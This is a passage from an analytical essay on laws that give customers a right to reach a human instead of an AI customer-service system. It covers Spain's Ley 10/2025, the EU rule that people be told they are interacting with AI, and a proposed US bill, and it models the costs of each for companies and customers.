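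Spain's law goes furthest. It covers basic services such as energy, water and transport, whatever the size of the company, and other businesses that have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in turnover or more than €43 million in assets. Companies must adapt by 28 December 2026 (KPMG, 2026). *Ley 10/2025* (BOE, 2025) lets customers ask for a person at any point in a chat or call, and requires companies to answer 95% of these requests in less than three minutes on average.

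A limit on the average wait still allows some customers to wait longer. If half of the customers get through at once and the other half wait five minutes, the average is two and a half minutes and the company complies. The slowest 5% of requests don't count.

The law also addresses the weaknesses that Reason found in California's bill. The company has to prove that it complied. It must measure its service every year, publish the results on its website and hire an accredited auditor to check that each measurement is within 5% of the true value. It must also tell customers who consent to a recording of a call or chat how to get the recording, so a Spanish household can keep evidence that an American household may lose when it closes the chat window.

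Most of the published figures measure speed, access and satisfaction, so a company could pass every audit while its AI gave wrong answers. Banks and phone companies mainly follow their own sector's rules, and the requirements to publish and audit don't apply to banks.

The EU's rule is much narrower. Since 2 August 2026, companies that supply AI systems have had to design them to tell people they are interacting with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). The rule covers chatbots and voice assistants unless it is already obvious that the person is dealing with AI, as the law firm Sidley explains. Because the duty falls on the supplier, a broadband company that buys a chatbot normally has to rely on its supplier to build in the notice. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,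 according to Faegre Drinker (2026). The rule does not stop a company that complies from making its service worse.

In July 2025, US Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced a bill to protect call-centre jobs. According to congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, customers would learn whether they had reached an AI and where the agent was, and could insist on an immediate transfer to a person in the US. The bill had not left its Senate committee by early 2026. Its requirement for immediate transfer is stricter than any of the other limits, and its location rule would protect American jobs whether or not agents abroad give worse service.

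### What a right to a person does to the calculation

A right to reach a person works without anyone having to measure quality. A customer who sees that the AI isn't helping can wait at most 15 minutes for a person, which costs $5 if their time is worth $20 an hour, instead of losing $80 to the AI's failure. This caps the customer's loss but reduces the company's saving, because the company pays for both the AI and the person.

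At the helpdesk with a million contacts a year, AI saves the company $5 million and costs customers $8 million. If half of the 200,000 customers with hard problems ask for a person as soon as the chat opens, the company spends another $1.2 million on staff. Failures fall by 45,000, which saves customers $3.6 million, while their ten-minute waits cost them about $330,000.

The deployer's gain falls from $3.4 million to about $2.9 million, with α still at 0.2, while customers' losses fall much further, from $6.4 million to $3.8 million. If more than about 70% of customers with hard problems asked for a person, the deployer would do better to send all of those contacts straight to its staff, because it would be paying for an AI that few of them used.

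The right to reach a person costs little if the AI is good, because few customers will use it, whereas a ban on automation costs most when the AI is best. But the right stays inexpensive only if customers judge the AI fairly, and the experiments on disclosure suggest that many won't. If half of the 800,000 customers with simple problems asked for a person because they disliked the idea of a bot, the company would lose $1.8 million of the $2.8 million it saves on those contacts.

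A right to reach a person reverses the usual problem, because the customer chooses and the company pays. A customer who values a chat with a person at $3 will wait three minutes for it, even though it costs the company $4.50. The company can recover that money by raising prices for everyone, including customers who were content with the AI. A small discount for trying the AI first would discourage some of these requests while still letting people who need a person reach one.

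Customers also have to ask for a person in time. Alibaba's workers did badly when they took over with customers who were already frustrated. That is a reason to prefer the California and Spanish rule, which gives access to a person at any point, to AB 578, which gives it after a failure. The right doesn't help a customer who believes a wrong answer about a cancellation fee, because that customer never asks for a person.

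The person a customer reaches may not be able to help. CalChamber asked whether any live representative would be enough or whether the representative would need the right skills. Under the final text, anyone who provides customer service for the business seems to qualify, so a company could comply by hiring people who paste in the AI's suggestions and have no authority to give refunds. Spain requires training for the staff who answer and lets a dissatisfied customer ask for a supervisor, who must take over within three minutes or contact the customer the same working day.
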